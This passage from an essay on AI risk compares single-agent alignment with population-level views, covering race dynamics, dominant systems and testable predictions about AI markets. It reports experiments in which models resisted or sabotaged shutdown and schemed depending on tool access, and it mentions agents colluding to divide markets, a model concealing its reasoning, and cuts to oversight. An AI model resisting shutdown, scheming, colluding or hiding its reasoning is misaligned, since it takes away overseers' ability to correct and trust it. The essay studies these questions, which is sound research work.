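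The answer changes if either failure is enough by itself. The risk is then 70%. Halving the chance of an alignment failure lowers it to 60%, and halving the chance of a coordination failure lowers it to 55%. Christiano and Critch disagreed about which case applies to human extinction. For smaller harms, one failure is clearly enough. For example, two sellers' agents can divide a market between them while serving their owners perfectly.

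Researchers on the population side can also reply that the value of additional work in each area has probably changed since Shah gave his opinion in 2021. The companies have since published 31 papers on human feedback, and another may add less than a first careful study of why customers renew AI agents. Much of the neglected work is also technical rather than diplomatic. For example, measuring how often copies of a model fail together takes programming and statistics.

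### If one system wins

Selection requires competitors, so if one AI system became powerful enough to stop any competitor from growing, its goals would matter far more than the market that produced it. Tarsney's result about power fits this argument, since his model is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. On this argument, a study of competing purchasing agents describes a temporary stage.

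The stage could still decide which system wins. In the race models, teams that skip precautions are more likely to finish first, so the winner may have worse or more poorly tested goals than the average competitor. A researcher who studied only the winner could not explain this or change it beforehand.

A dominant system might also contain a population, since it would probably run as many copies, and copies of one model can behave differently. Almost all the agents near the attack on Hugging Face ran on the same model, yet some organised the work while others refused to join. If the copies could change themselves and compete for computing power, Lewontin's conditions might hold among them. But under instrumental convergence, a powerful agent has a reason to keep its goals intact, and so to stop its copies from drifting. We don't know whether it could, but it would have better tools than any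 laboratory has now.

Some philosophers doubt that people should hope for a single dominant system. *The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several superintelligent systems is likely to be safer, because people are less likely to lose all power in it. Kulveit and colleagues would say that people can also lose power gradually in such a world. If *The Polarity Problem* is right, though, preparing for many systems is part of reaching the better outcome, and the dominant-system argument has the priorities in the wrong order.

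### Whether aligned AI would solve the rest

Another reason to start with single agents is that aligned ones could help with the other problems. Shulman made a version of this argument when he said honest AI advisers would warn leaders of a coming disaster. Aligned AI could also draft agreements, check whether each side was keeping them, and find bargains people had overlooked.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress brings, but points out that other problems will arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them in advance.

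Two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and racing costs each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 40 on average to each, so both would rather split the prize evenly and get 50. Once one country has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 80 on average to it, so it will refuse an even split. An excellent adviser who arrives at that point can explain the situation perfectly to the leading country and still not produce an agreement.

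It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. An adviser that faithfully serves one company will help that company bargain, and may help it collude. But an honest adviser would at least not hide the consequences from its owner, who might then ask for rules that bind everyone.

### Deception without generations

The single-agent view clearly does better at explaining how deception could begin. Boudry and Friederich objected that an evolutionary account needs many generations of systems, each slightly more deceptive than the last. An account based on training needs only one model, which learns during a single training run that it gets better results by hiding something.

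Researchers can study shutdown resistance and scheming directly, without a market, and find behavior that sales figures could not have revealed. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models to see whether they would interfere with a shutdown. Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials, and some models sabotaged the shutdown program. In another experiment, Hopman and colleagues found that scheming was fragile, since removing one tool reduced it from 59% of cases to 3%. However, closer oversight sometimes made it more common.

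Population researchers can also use Hopman and colleagues' result. If the same rates held outside the laboratory, and one customer in ten gave its agents the tool, agents would scheme in about 9% of cases on average. If the tool proved useful and six customers in ten adopted it, the average would rise to about 37%, even though no model had changed. Single-agent tests can measure the scheming rates with and without the tool, but researchers would have to study the market to learn how many customers are in each group. The rates come from staged situations, however, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents scheme now.

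### Explaining everything after the fact

Critics have a more basic complaint, that evolutionary explanations fit any result. One can say that selection favoured trust if honest AI agents take over a market, and that it favoured deception if dishonest ones do. Richard Lewontin, whose conditions the evolutionary version relies on, made a similar complaint about his own field. In 1979 he and Stephen Jay Gould criticised biologists who treated every trait as an adaptation and invented a new story when one failed.

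Loose claims that "selection favours" selfishness can fairly be called untestable. Citing the Price equation doesn't help, because it is true of every population whatever happens. Single-agent theories can have the same weakness, because good behaviour during a test fits both an honest model and a scheming one. Proponents of either view should say in advance what result would prove them wrong. None of the three predictions below comes from a published study, and each could fail.

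**Changes in market share will affect average record-keeping, as will retraining.** Where buyers compare prices but rarely read records, agents that keep poor records should gain customers even if no vendor changes its product. Researchers could follow 20 competing products for two years and use the Price equation to separate the effects of changing market shares and new versions. If average record-keeping fell by ten points and nine of them came from vendors' retraining, selection among products would explain very little, and studying how each vendor trains its model would make more sense.

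**Buyers' knowledge will change which faults persist.** When independent testers publish how often each product makes false reports, products that make many should lose customers, and the fault should decline faster than similar faults whose rates nobody publishes. If customers ignore the figures, lack of information did not keep the fault common. GPT-6 Astra, which stayed within its authority but concealed more of its reasoning, does not count as a success for this prediction because the prediction was partly based on it.

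**Close rivals will cut oversight together.** Among companies with equally good AI, those whose closest competitors have just reduced human review should reduce their own more over the next year than companies without close competitors. This prediction may well be wrong. Reviewers' comments also grew sparser in open-source projects, which mostly have no customers to lose, so the volume of code alone may explain the decline. If companies without close rivals cut review just as quickly, hiring more reviewers would do more to restore it than a rule that binds all competitors.
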